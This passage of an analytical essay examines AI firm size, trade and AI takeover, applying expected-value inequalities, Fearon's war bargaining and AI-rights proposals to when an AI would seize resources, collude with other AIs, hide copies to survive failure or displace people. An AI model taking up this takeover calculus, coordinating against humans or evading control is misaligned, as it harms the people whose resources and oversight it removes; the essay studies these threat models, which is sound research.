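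In the model's main example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so a firm is held back by its weaker one. The model therefore defines competence as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is only 1.8 for a coder or writer working alone, since 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills and has a competence of 5. Teams like this can outcompete an AI that is more capable than the average person. To dominate, an AI has to beat the best organisation its rivals can form, which is harder than beating the best individual.

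For a firm with m members, competence L and average coordination y, the example uses this equation:

output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y ÷ (1+m)

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing the work, which come quickly and then level off. The term (1+m)^y represents what each member gains from colleagues' work. Dividing by 1+m accounts for the strain on members' attention as the firm grows. If y is below one, this strain eventually outweighs the gains.

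To find the most productive size, take the logarithm of the right-hand side and set its derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives 1.75/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), so the best size is:

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The table applies both equations, with a competence of 1.

| Average coordination (y) | Best size (m*) | Output per member at best size | Output per member with a million members |
|---|---|---|---|
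| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 | about 43 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.01 | no limit | no maximum | 6.6 |

Coders and writers in the example score 0.75 for coordination. Two other workers, the coordinators, have the lowest score on both tasks, at 1 each, but score 0.97 for coordination. Adding a coordinator to a team of six raises the team's best size to seven. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in such a firm.

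As y approaches one, the best size rises steeply and the penalty for exceeding it shrinks. With y at 0.75, a firm of a million produces 93 per cent less per member than a firm of the best size, six. With y at 0.99, the best size is 174, and a firm of a million produces only about 7 per cent less per member. A well-known brand or cheaper chips could make up for that 7 per cent. Very large firms might therefore outcompete smaller ones when y is still somewhat below one, even though the model's formal threshold is exactly one.

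Competence multiplies output by the same factor at every firm size, so it does not affect the best size and does not appear in the formula for m*. In the example, AI agents with the average person's abilities work best in firms of about seven, and that remains true if their task skills rise above every human's. On this model, an AI could become far better than people at every task without creating any pressure towards larger firms.

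This holds only while the firm keeps the same mix of members. Suppose coordination is 0.75 for people and 0.95 for AI agents. A firm that is half AI averages 0.85 and works best with about 11 members. Coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so a growing firm has a reason to replace people with AI. Its best size is 16 or 17 members when three-quarters of them are AI, and 34 when all of them are. If AI agents coordinate worse than people, replacing people with them lowers the average and holds growth back.

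The best size also refers to the number of members, not to sales. The example includes a niche market in which buyers would take at most 200 units, even if they were free. Seven AI agents with a coordination of 0.78 and a competence of 10 could make about 205 units. Competence alone could therefore let a very small firm supply all of a small market.

### When one firm serves the whole market

When coordination (y) is above one, a larger firm always produces more per member, so it can undersell a smaller one. But the advantage may grow slowly. If y is 1.01, each doubling of output cuts the cost per unit by only about 0.7 per cent once the gains from dividing the work have levelled off, so a firm has to sell an enormous amount before the savings become large.

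This is why a single giant firm appears in the model only where demand is very large. Imas and colleagues prove that as demand grows without limit, an industry with AI coordination below one expands by adding more firms of limited size, and each firm's market share shrinks towards zero. If AI coordination is above one, the same growth in demand leads to almost all output coming from firms as large as the market itself.

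They conclude that an economy near the threshold could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark. The change appears gentler in the table's example, where moving from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output of a million-member firm by about a third and makes little difference to a small one. Even so, a forecaster who watched only the task scores of individual models could miss it.

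After that, the giant firm may keep its market with a smaller workforce, because further improvements in coordination let fewer agents make everything that buyers want.

Smaller firms can survive in niche markets, where sales are too small for the giant's advantage to matter much. In the example's superintelligence scenario, one AI firm supplies the large market, while human coders and writers keep their jobs in the niche market alongside AI firms. They do so through comparative advantage, accepting wages low enough to offset their lower output. The human coordinators lose their jobs because the AI no longer needs them.

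The humans' survival depends heavily on what they cost. In that scenario, people will work for a quarter of what it costs to run an AI agent. Imas and colleagues also tried a version in which the two cost the same and the AI's task skills were fixed at 4. When AI coordination reached about 0.85, well before the threshold, the human firms disappeared and all twelve coders and writers lost their jobs. The model leaves no work for humans if machines cost no more than people and are better than any possible mix of people at everything, so niches are a stronger reason to expect several firms than to expect human ones.

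### What the result depends on

Imas and colleagues offer these outcomes as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, "not empirical forecasts". They call the equation for output a little "ad hoc". The threshold does not depend on that equation, because they also prove it for a much more general model.

Even the general model assumes that output eventually grows as a fixed power of the firm's size. Coordination might be 1.01 among a hundred agents but only 0.9 among a million, in which case the giant firm would never appear. Nobody has run an organisation of a billion AI agents, so coordination at that scale is unknown. Imas and colleagues estimate that coordination in today's much smaller AI teams is well below one.

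In the example, a firm's average coordination also determines how well it scales, so one bad member among a million makes almost no difference. One bad member may do more harm in a real group. Xian and colleagues consider groups of agents much easier to manipulate than a single model, partly because a defective component can affect the rest.

A firm in the model can rent any number of AI agents at a constant price. A real firm trying to grow as large as the world market would have to compete for chips and electricity, which would raise its costs as it expanded. Imas and colleagues think such capacity limits, along with regulation, competition among AI providers and rigid supply contracts, would probably prevent what they call a "firm singularity".

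Every firm also has access to the same AI, so the giant wins because of its size rather than a technological lead. In the growth models, one project may have much better AI than anyone else. Adding such a lead would make concentration more likely, particularly if the leader refused to rent out its best system.

Distinguishing competence from coordination is useful, but the two may not be fully independent. An agent that plans and explains itself better will probably also be easier to work with. If progress in one ability usually brings progress in the other, more competent AI would lead to larger firms after all. Yudkowsky's side of the argument would predict this, since an AI that could redesign itself could presumably work on its coordination too.

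### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

AI could also make firms smaller by making markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that much of the cost of using markets is the human labour of looking up prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. AI agents may soon do all of this very cheaply. An agent can compare quotes from many suppliers at once and start negotiating long in advance, for example in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

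Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. If AI agents make it cheaper to deal with suppliers and the cost of managing stays the same, firms should shrink, though Shahidi and colleagues do not say so outright. The bakery chain bought its mill to avoid spending $5,000 a month on dealing with an outside supplier. If an AI agent could deal with one for $500 a month, the chain should sell the mill, which costs $3,000 a month to manage.

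But the same agent might also cut the cost of managing the mill to $200, in which case the chain should keep the mill. Coase made this point in 1937 about the telephone, which lowered both kinds of cost. Whether an invention makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost it lowers more.

Each of the newer papers focuses on one side of this comparison. *Organizing Intelligence* models firms that hire members and sell a finished product but never buy from one another, so cheaper contracts cannot shrink them. Shahidi and colleagues focus on markets and explicitly exclude superintelligence, so their argument applies best to the next few years.

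Hadfield and Koh describe how AI agents could improve both markets and firms. Agents that shop around and check prices would reduce friction in markets. Inside a firm, agents produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve every copy. What an agent learns in one industry may also help it in another. In a model that Koh developed with two other economists, if AI also makes it cheaper to combine many different capabilities in one organisation, the economy could shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that span many industries.

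There is some reason to expect the cost of managing to fall further than the cost of using markets. Two agents in the same firm can share everything they know, but agents working for a buyer and a seller have to keep secrets from each other. Cheap communication also creates new costs in markets. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of employers who receive so many AI-assisted job applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. They also expect some sellers to make prices deliberately confusing. However, Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents might be able to read one another's source code, which could let rival firms trust each other more than human negotiators can. Nobody has measured the balance between these effects, which probably differs by industry.

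Firms could also be small while their suppliers are concentrated, as in Grace's case of one company that supplies all the world's AI. Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for the underlying models if agent suppliers turn out to need their own models. Under Coase's theory, the customers of a single supplier would be separate firms, even though the supplier could switch off all their agents.

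### Market share and political control

A firm could supply the whole world without taking it over, because a takeover happens without people's consent. These models assume consent, and Coase likewise distinguished firms, which arise voluntarily because they are efficient, from planning that a government imposes. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a newcomer can reorganise an industry only if no worker or consumer ends up worse off. Every firm in the model only breaks even, so the giant firm earns no monopoly profit even though it makes almost all the sales.

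Real monopolists can make large profits, but they still depend on the law. Hadfield and Koh note that corporate law creates firms and that trade relies on property rights and contracts. Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of American oil, yet it had to break up when the Supreme Court ordered it to in 1911.

The East India Company became a ruler, but it needed an army as well as trade to rule, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. An AI company would be harder to dissolve if the courts, police and army that had to enforce its dissolution all ran on its agents. This power would come from where the agents worked and whom they obeyed, so a company might have it with a modest market share, and would not gain it just by selling all the world's bread.

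Diseconomies of scale also restrain a ruler less than a firm. If a firm grows too large, leaner rivals can undersell it, and people can go back to trading in the market if its managers run it badly, but a ruler can forbid both. The Soviet government directed most of its country's production by central plan for about sixty years, despite the problems Hayek described and while competing with richer countries. A world ruler would have no outside competitors and might survive its own inefficiency for much longer. Diseconomies of scale would endanger it more during the takeover, when rivals could still exploit them.

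## Models of the choice between trade and takeover

An AI strong enough to attempt a takeover would have to compare what it could seize with what it already earns by trading. Even a company that supplies the whole market needs customers, whereas a ruler can take what it wants. Economists usually expect unequal partners to trade because of comparative advantage, the argument that divided the Extropians in August 1999.

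### Trade when one side is better at everything

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates comparative advantage with two people. Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is twice as fast, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty and saves $200.

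An AI could hire people for the same reason. Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computer time a week and needs 100 server repairs a week. In an hour, it can either produce ten research results or direct robots that make five repairs. A group of human technicians also works 100 hours a week in total. They can produce one research result in ten hours or make one repair in an hour. The AI is therefore 100 times as productive as the technicians at research and five times as productive at repairs.

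Without trade, the AI spends 20 hours on repairs and produces 800 results in the other 80, while the technicians produce 10. Both sides gain if the AI instead gives the technicians one result for each repair, because it then produces 1,000 results and keeps 900, and they receive 100.

But the technicians' homes, food and heating take up land and energy that could be used for more computers. If that land and energy would provide 5 more hours of computer time a week, driving the technicians out would leave the AI with 850 results. The AI gets more results from trade, even if driving them out takes no resources.

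A later version of the AI makes 50 repairs an hour instead of five, and its more efficient chips could get 30 hours of computing from the same land and energy. It now trades only 0.15 results for a repair, because it gives up only 0.2 results when it makes one itself.

| Results per week | Early AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, if it ignores the technicians | 800 | 980 |
| AI, if it trades with them | 900 | 985 |
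| AI, if it displaces them | 850 | 1,280 |
| Technicians' wages | 100 | 15 |
| Value to the AI of their land and energy | 50 | 300 |

Comparative advantage still holds for the later AI, because both sides earn 5 more results by trading than by working alone. But the AI would earn 295 more by displacing the technicians than by trading with them. If the technicians have to outbid the AI for land and energy, their upkeep costs 300 results, and their wages cover a twentieth of that. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 1999. The example shows that an AI can reach this point by becoming more efficient, without changing its goals.

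The technicians' fate then depends mostly on what they own. If they own the land and the AI respects their title, they could rent out half of it for ten times their wages. Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about multipolar outcomes, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a later part of the reading guide to his book. Wages would fall to roughly the price of a machine that does the same work, perhaps too little to live on, while people who owned capital would become very wealthy. The economist Tyler Cowen was more hopeful and expected the newly rich to employ everyone else as coaches, companions and personal servants. That would help people whose employers are human, but an AI may not want these services.

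Salib and Goldstein accept that trade fails if humans need the resource that limits the AI. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power stations and let people starve. An AI short of computer chips might keep hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live. Salib and Goldstein expect a more capable AI to have fewer such conflicts with humans, because it could, for example, end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But making chips also takes land, energy and materials. An AI that could build its own chip factories would have a use for all three, so a shortage of chips may protect people only while factories are slow to build.

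### When weaker agents stop buying

Trade can also end without anyone seizing anything. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with a constant total amount of money. Every agent spends a fixed share of its money on its own products and the rest on other agents' products, and tries to maximize its long-run satisfaction per round.

With two agents, neither buys from the other unless both can get at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar by doing so. Suppose one agent already spends everything on the other's products. If the second agent does the same, each holds half the money on average. If the second buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money, because it never pays any out. Buying from the first agent therefore halves the second's budget, which is worthwhile only if the first agent's products are at least twice as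 good per dollar. Even when both agents' products are that good, an economy in which neither buys from the other remains stable, because an agent that started buying while the other did not would lose all its money.

The result about superintelligence involves two strong agents and two weak ones. Cai and colleagues assume that a dollar always buys more satisfaction from a strong seller than from a weak one. The strong agents therefore never buy from the weak ones, and any money the weak agents spend on the strong agents' products never comes back to them. The weak agents are better off not buying from the strong ones, so the two pairs become separate economies. The superintelligences are "useless" in that they contribute nothing to weaker agents.

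Most of this follows from the assumption about what a dollar buys. In the technicians' example, the AI is better at repairs but hires people anyway, because they charge less than it would spend doing the repairs itself. The weak agents in the model cannot cut their prices, and Cai and colleagues leave modelling different types of product to future work. In a real economy, sellers running out of money would lower their prices until somebody bought. The model is more convincing once weak agents have nothing to offer that anyone would buy at any price. Strong agents that buy nothing from weaker ones would also lose no trade by displacing them.

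### When an attempt at takeover pays

An agent that cares only about its expected gains should attempt a takeover if:

chance of success × prize − cost of the attempt > share available through trade

Suppose an AI can get 20 per cent of the world's resources by trading. It could instead try to take all of them, but it would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent whether or not it succeeded. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the attempt has an expected gain of 40 per cent (50 − 10), which is better than trade. With a 25 per cent chance, the expected gain is only 15 per cent, and the AI should keep trading. The two options are equal when the chance of success is 30 per cent.

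This threshold assumes that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing and that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. In the table, one feature of the example changes at a time.

| Case | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| The AI has no property and can expect none | 10% |
| Failure leaves the AI with half its former share | 22% |
| Continued trade would make its share half as large again | 40% |
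| A fifth of the resources satisfies it 60% as well as all of them | 70% |

An AI that could hide copies of itself might survive a failed attack, which makes attacking more attractive. The last case corresponds to More's suggestion in 2026 that some machines would settle for enough. In Yudkowsky's invented payoffs from 2008, sharing was worth only 1 per cent as much as conquest. If attacking lost an AI with those payoffs 10 per cent of the value of conquest, whether or not it won, it would attack if it had more than an 11 per cent chance of winning.

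In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave reasons why a machine might use a decisive strategic advantage that a human government would leave unused. Few people would bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Governments also contain people with scruples, who may fear that some of their colleagues will seize power after a victory. A machine might value each further unit of resources as much as the last, and its parts might trust one another completely. These are reasons to expect a machine to have a lower threshold for takeover, but they depend on its goals, which nobody can yet infer from its design.

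### Rivals who resist and rivals who join in

The chance of success also depends on who else joins the fight. Suppose it equals the attacker's share of the total strength on all sides. An AI as strong as the defenders then wins half the time. If other powers that together have twice the AI's strength join the defenders, its chance falls to a quarter, and the AI with a 20 per cent share should trade rather than attack.

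Under this rule, an agent whose share of the world's wealth matches its share of the world's strength never gains by attacking everyone at once, because its chance of winning everything equals the share it already has, and the war would use up resources. The agents most likely to attack have a much larger share of the strength than of the wealth, such as an AI that runs a country's computers but owns nothing.

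Rivals may not resist together, though. Suppose one AI has 40 per cent of the world's strength and six others have 10 per cent each. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the square of its strength, so a modest lead in strength brings a large lead in the odds. The strongest AI then has a 31 per cent chance of beating all six together. If it can fight them one at a time while the rest stand by, and it adds each loser's strength to its own, it has an 84 per cent chance of beating them all. Each rival would like the others to do the fighting, and a fast attack might be over before they had agreed on a response.

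Some AIs might join the attacker. Suppose ten AIs are together as strong as humanity, and each earns 2 per cent of the world's resources through trade. If one rebels and the other nine help to stop it, it has a 5 per cent chance of winning, so its expected gain is less than the 10 per cent cost. If all ten rebel together, they have a 50 per cent chance, and the attempt is worth 4 per cent of the world's resources to each of them, twice what each earns by trading. In that case the ten AIs act as one agent with a 20 per cent share.

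Copies of one AI system could find it especially easy to coordinate. Salib and Goldstein argue that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they should be treated as a single decision-maker. They also think the first such system might attract so much investment that few competitors would follow. A world with many AI agents could therefore be much closer to a singleton than it looks.

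Conspirators with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the world, and each would have reason to fear the others after they had won. AIs may be able to get around this by reading one another's source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, shows how programs can cooperate safely this way, with each cooperating if it can prove that the other will. AIs could use such methods to keep the peace among themselves or to plan an attack together. Humans have no source code to show, so they would find it harder to join either kind of agreement.

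### Why anyone fights at all

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each state can therefore expect an average of $30 from war ($50 − $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

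The same applies to the AI with a 20 per cent share and an even chance of victory. A takeover attempt is worth 40 per cent to the AI and, if its opponents would lose as much from the war, 40 per cent to everyone else. Any agreement that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent would leave both sides better off than a war. The takeover inequality therefore shows when an AI has reason to reject its present share, but a war follows only if something prevents a new agreement. Fearon identified three such obstacles.

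One is private information. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could compare what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia would not have believed its claims and explaining its battle plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

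An AI that had found a way into a rival's computers would be in Japan's position, since proving it would reveal which vulnerability the rival needed to fix. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because secrecy would make their abilities harder to estimate. But misjudged strength probably doesn't fully explain war. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that theories based on information often explain long conflicts poorly, presumably because each side soon learns from fighting how strong the other is.

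A second obstacle is a prize that the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, since rulers can usually add money or territory to a deal, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Even if control of a singleton looks indivisible, AIs could draw lots for it and promise the losers a fixed share of the resources, but nobody could make the winner keep that promise.

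Fearon called this a commitment problem. He compared it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. A large advantage to striking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins everything 70 per cent of the time, and each side's losses from fighting are worth 10 per cent of the total. Each side then needs at least 60 per cent to prefer peace, and no division gives both that much. Cyberattacks may give the attacker this kind of advantage if a defender can lose control of its weapons before it responds.

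### Why a fast-growing power cannot promise restraint

Commitment is even harder when one side is growing quickly. Suppose an AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting at any time. War this year is then worth 20 per cent of the prize to the AI and 60 per cent to everyone else. Both sides would be better off than in a war this year if the AI promised to take 30 per cent forever.

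Next year the AI will have no reason to keep that promise. Its opponents will then have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, and the losses from fighting would cancel out what they could expect to gain. The AI can therefore demand everything, and they will accept. The most the AI can offer them now is everything it has this year. If a year is worth a tenth of the whole future, its opponents get 10 per cent by waiting and 60 per cent by attacking now. So they attack, even though both sides know each other's strength and would prefer the deal.

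This can happen even if the AI is honest. It could intend to take only 30 per cent, but its opponents know that nobody will be able to hold it to that once it is stronger. Fearon pointed out that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, to avoid the peace it would later have to accept. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once its army had grown.

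In this model, a slower rise in the AI's chance of victory would prevent war but not the loss of control. If that chance grew by only two percentage points a year, waiting would be worth about 62 per cent to the AI's opponents (10 per cent from this year's concessions and 52 per cent from later years), slightly more than they would get from war. The AI could keep the peace by making concessions each year until its chance of victory reached 90 per cent, but its opponents would then still end up with nothing.

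One remedy is for the rising power to give up some of the strength it is about to gain. European states that won territory sometimes let their rivals take compensation elsewhere, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. A company or state with a leading AI could likewise share the system with its rivals or let them control some of the chips it runs on. This would work only if the rivals could check that it had not kept a better system for itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also uses Fearon's account, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war among states, especially because of commitment problems.

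### Rights and shared law

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think legal rights for AIs could make peace more attractive to both humans and AIs. Under present law, an AI is property. Its owner can delete it and keep whatever it earns, so an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has nothing to gain from behaving well. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other.

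| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as computer time in exchange for a vaccine. If every such exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

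Fearon used the example of gunslingers to argue that repetition cannot secure cooperation when one betrayal may eliminate the victim for good. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by making trade worth more in the long run than even a perfect surprise attack, so their result depends on the size of the gains from trade. They leave out discounting, the lower value an agent puts on later gains, and expect that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges required. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed.

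The model also treats conquest as a one-time gain, while the gains from trade keep accumulating. A real conqueror could invest what it had seized. The later AI in the technicians' example, for instance, would build computers on their land. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after AIs receive rights, because neither side wants to keep the peace while the other attacks. They hope that the law would help by showing each side what to expect from the other.

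The proposal is most persuasive for AIs of moderate power, the case it was designed for. In the takeover inequality, giving an AI property raises the chance of success it needs before it will attack, from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. But the property could also help the AI become strong enough to exceed the new threshold. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They accept that no rights would restrain an AI that could win at almost no risk and had no use for human work.

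Hanson expects shared law to protect people even after their labour has lost its value. In 2009 he compared humanity to someone choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they most need a country whose younger inhabitants respect property. If AIs used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, taking from humans would weaken rules that the AIs needed too. This argument requires several AIs, since a singleton would have no equals to keep the peace with.

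The AIs would also have to find it hard to make an exception for humans. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated everything its victims owned and often pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Lenders could not recover what imprisoned merchants owed them, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones. Hanson's argument implies this kind of damage to everyone else's trade. But the Inquisition survived until 1821, so a society can rob one group for centuries while its other members go on using the courts.

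### Many powers or one

In a four-hour debate in 2025, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller drew opposite conclusions about what to do. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, which reproduces the organisers' description, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building a superintelligence. Miller considers a singleton the greatest danger and thinks such a ban would make one more likely. He would rather spread power widely and preserve human institutions while AI develops.

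A pause could favour a singleton in at least two ways. A body with the power to inspect and shut down every large data centre might become the world's highest authority. Or a secret project might continue while its law-abiding rivals paused, and then face no AI of similar strength. Neither danger exists if the treaty's members share control of enforcement and can detect secret projects, but both conditions are difficult to meet.

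Miller and Yudkowsky also discussed whether secure software could protect people. One example was seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified. Widespread use of such software would help whether there are many AIs or few, because attacks would need more resources and be less likely to succeed. But the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer, which they also discussed, is an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighboring rows, so it can break a program that contains no errors.

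A balance of power protects humans only if some of the AIs have a reason to defend them. If humans own things the AIs want to buy, or if the AIs' own security depends on the same laws, an attack on humans also threatens the AIs. Otherwise, the AIs could divide human property among themselves without a fight, and having ten AIs instead of one would only reduce each one's share. Miller's strategy therefore requires people to stay useful or legally protected as the AIs improve. Yudkowsky's treaty also has a commitment problem, because it requires states to promise restraint when the first state to break its promise might soon be too strong to punish.

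## Measured returns to ability in people, games and AI models

An AI's chance of winning a fight and its earnings from trade both depend on how much more it can do than its rivals. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

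He expected time to limit progress in many sciences, because cells grow at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A lack of data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and clinical trials slow changes that would work technically. Physics also limits how fast signals travel and how densely engineers can pack transistors.

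Amodei thought that intelligence would gradually make it possible to work around most of these limits, for example through faster experiments or better clinical trials. He guessed that biologists could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast if many more of them were talented. There is reasonable evidence that good ideas are scarce. The same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill, although people who make one also tend to get more money and better laboratories for the next. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

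### Ability and earnings

The largest body of measurements concerns people. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

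This result describes how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. Suppose a company picks its chief executive at random from its 20 most able managers. The person chosen earns far more than the other 19 but is, on average, no more able, so ability levels off among the top earners. Ability still mattered a great deal, because nobody outside the 20 could get the job. Researchers who sorted Swedish conscripts by test score instead of by income found no plateau. According to *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, earnings rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers and at a similar rate across the rest of the range.

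The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and found that the relationship between earnings and ability was steepest among the highest earners. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent (summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024).

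Terviö (2023), in an earlier note on the Finnish data titled *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, could not explain the difference from Sweden. He suggested that the two countries might draw the line between wages and investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden might not have tried very hard on the test.

The Finnish figures also show that cognitive ability leaves much of the difference in earnings unexplained. The top 1 per cent of earners were, on average, only at the 80th percentile of cognitive scores, so many men with higher scores earned less. A separate test of traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation predicted earnings in much the same way. High cognitive scores matter more for becoming an inventor. Terviö cites a finding that about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the top score in visual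 and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

### Differences among the most able

In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) attribute the common belief that ability stops mattering above some threshold to tests that were too easy. Their long-term study gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to gifted children of about 13. At 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, which would have hidden the differences between them.

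Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all from the top 1 per cent in ability, into quarters by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned doctorates, published research, obtained patents and reached the top 5 per cent of incomes. In one comparison from the study, 50 per cent of the highest scorers had a doctorate by age 33, compared with 30 per cent of those who had scored closer to 500 on the test and about 1 per cent of Americans in general (Medical Xpress, 2007). The highest scorers' odds of earning a doctorate were therefore 2.3 times those of the lower scorers, although most schools would treat both groups as equally gifted.

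*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed research on whether ability stops contributing to creativity above a threshold, and found little consistent evidence that it does. Several studies that reported a threshold were small, and they placed it at different levels. But the overall relationship is weak. One analysis the paper cites found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, so test scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. That analysis excluded gifted groups and relied mostly on people's reports of their own achievements, which probably made the relationship look weaker than it is.

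These studies do not measure returns to intelligence far outside the human range, since everyone in them had a brain of the same basic design. Gifted children may also have had better teaching. IQ also has no natural unit. Test designers set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 130 does not mean 30 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. A different scale could turn a straight-line relationship between IQ and income into a curve without changing anyone's ability or pay.

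### Why national averages predict more than individual scores

*National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), by the economist Garett Jones, reports that an extra 15 IQ points go with about 15 per cent higher wages for people within a country, but with 150 per cent higher productivity between countries. At the rate for individual wages, a 150 per cent difference would require a gap of almost 100 points.

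Jones suggests several ways people might benefit from the ability of those around them. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so a country with many of them may save and invest more. They also cooperate more in experiments with repeated games and seem more likely to vote for policies that favour trade. Ability may also matter more where a single mistake ruins the product. Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product takes 20 steps and each worker gets a step right 95 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of the products work. Raising each worker's reliability to 99 per cent more than doubles that share, to 82 per cent.

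The national figures are weak evidence for these explanations. Jones relies on estimates by Richard Lynn and acknowledges that some of them come from whatever school classes were available. Other researchers have strongly criticised the estimates as unrepresentative, especially for poor countries. Causation probably also runs from wealth to test scores, since richer countries can afford better food, schools and water. Jones cites studies that link arsenic in drinking water and lead in children's blood to lower scores. He also notes that immigrants to the United States from different Asian and Pacific countries differ in average wages by only 20 to 30 per cent, which suggests that much of the gap between countries comes from their institutions and equipment.

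The O-ring explanation would apply most directly to AI, because copies of one program could do every step of a long process. Patience and voting matter less for a single owner, who decides how much to invest and doesn't need anyone's vote.

### Playing strength and missing pieces

Games allow cleaner measurements, because the rules are fixed and computers can play thousands of matches. Doubling a chess program's speed has typically added 50 to 70 rating points. A lead of 60 points gives an expected score of 59 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. If every doubling added 60 points, a program made about a thousand times faster by ten doublings would have an expected score of 97 per cent against the original. But later doublings add less, partly because very strong programs draw most of their games against each other.

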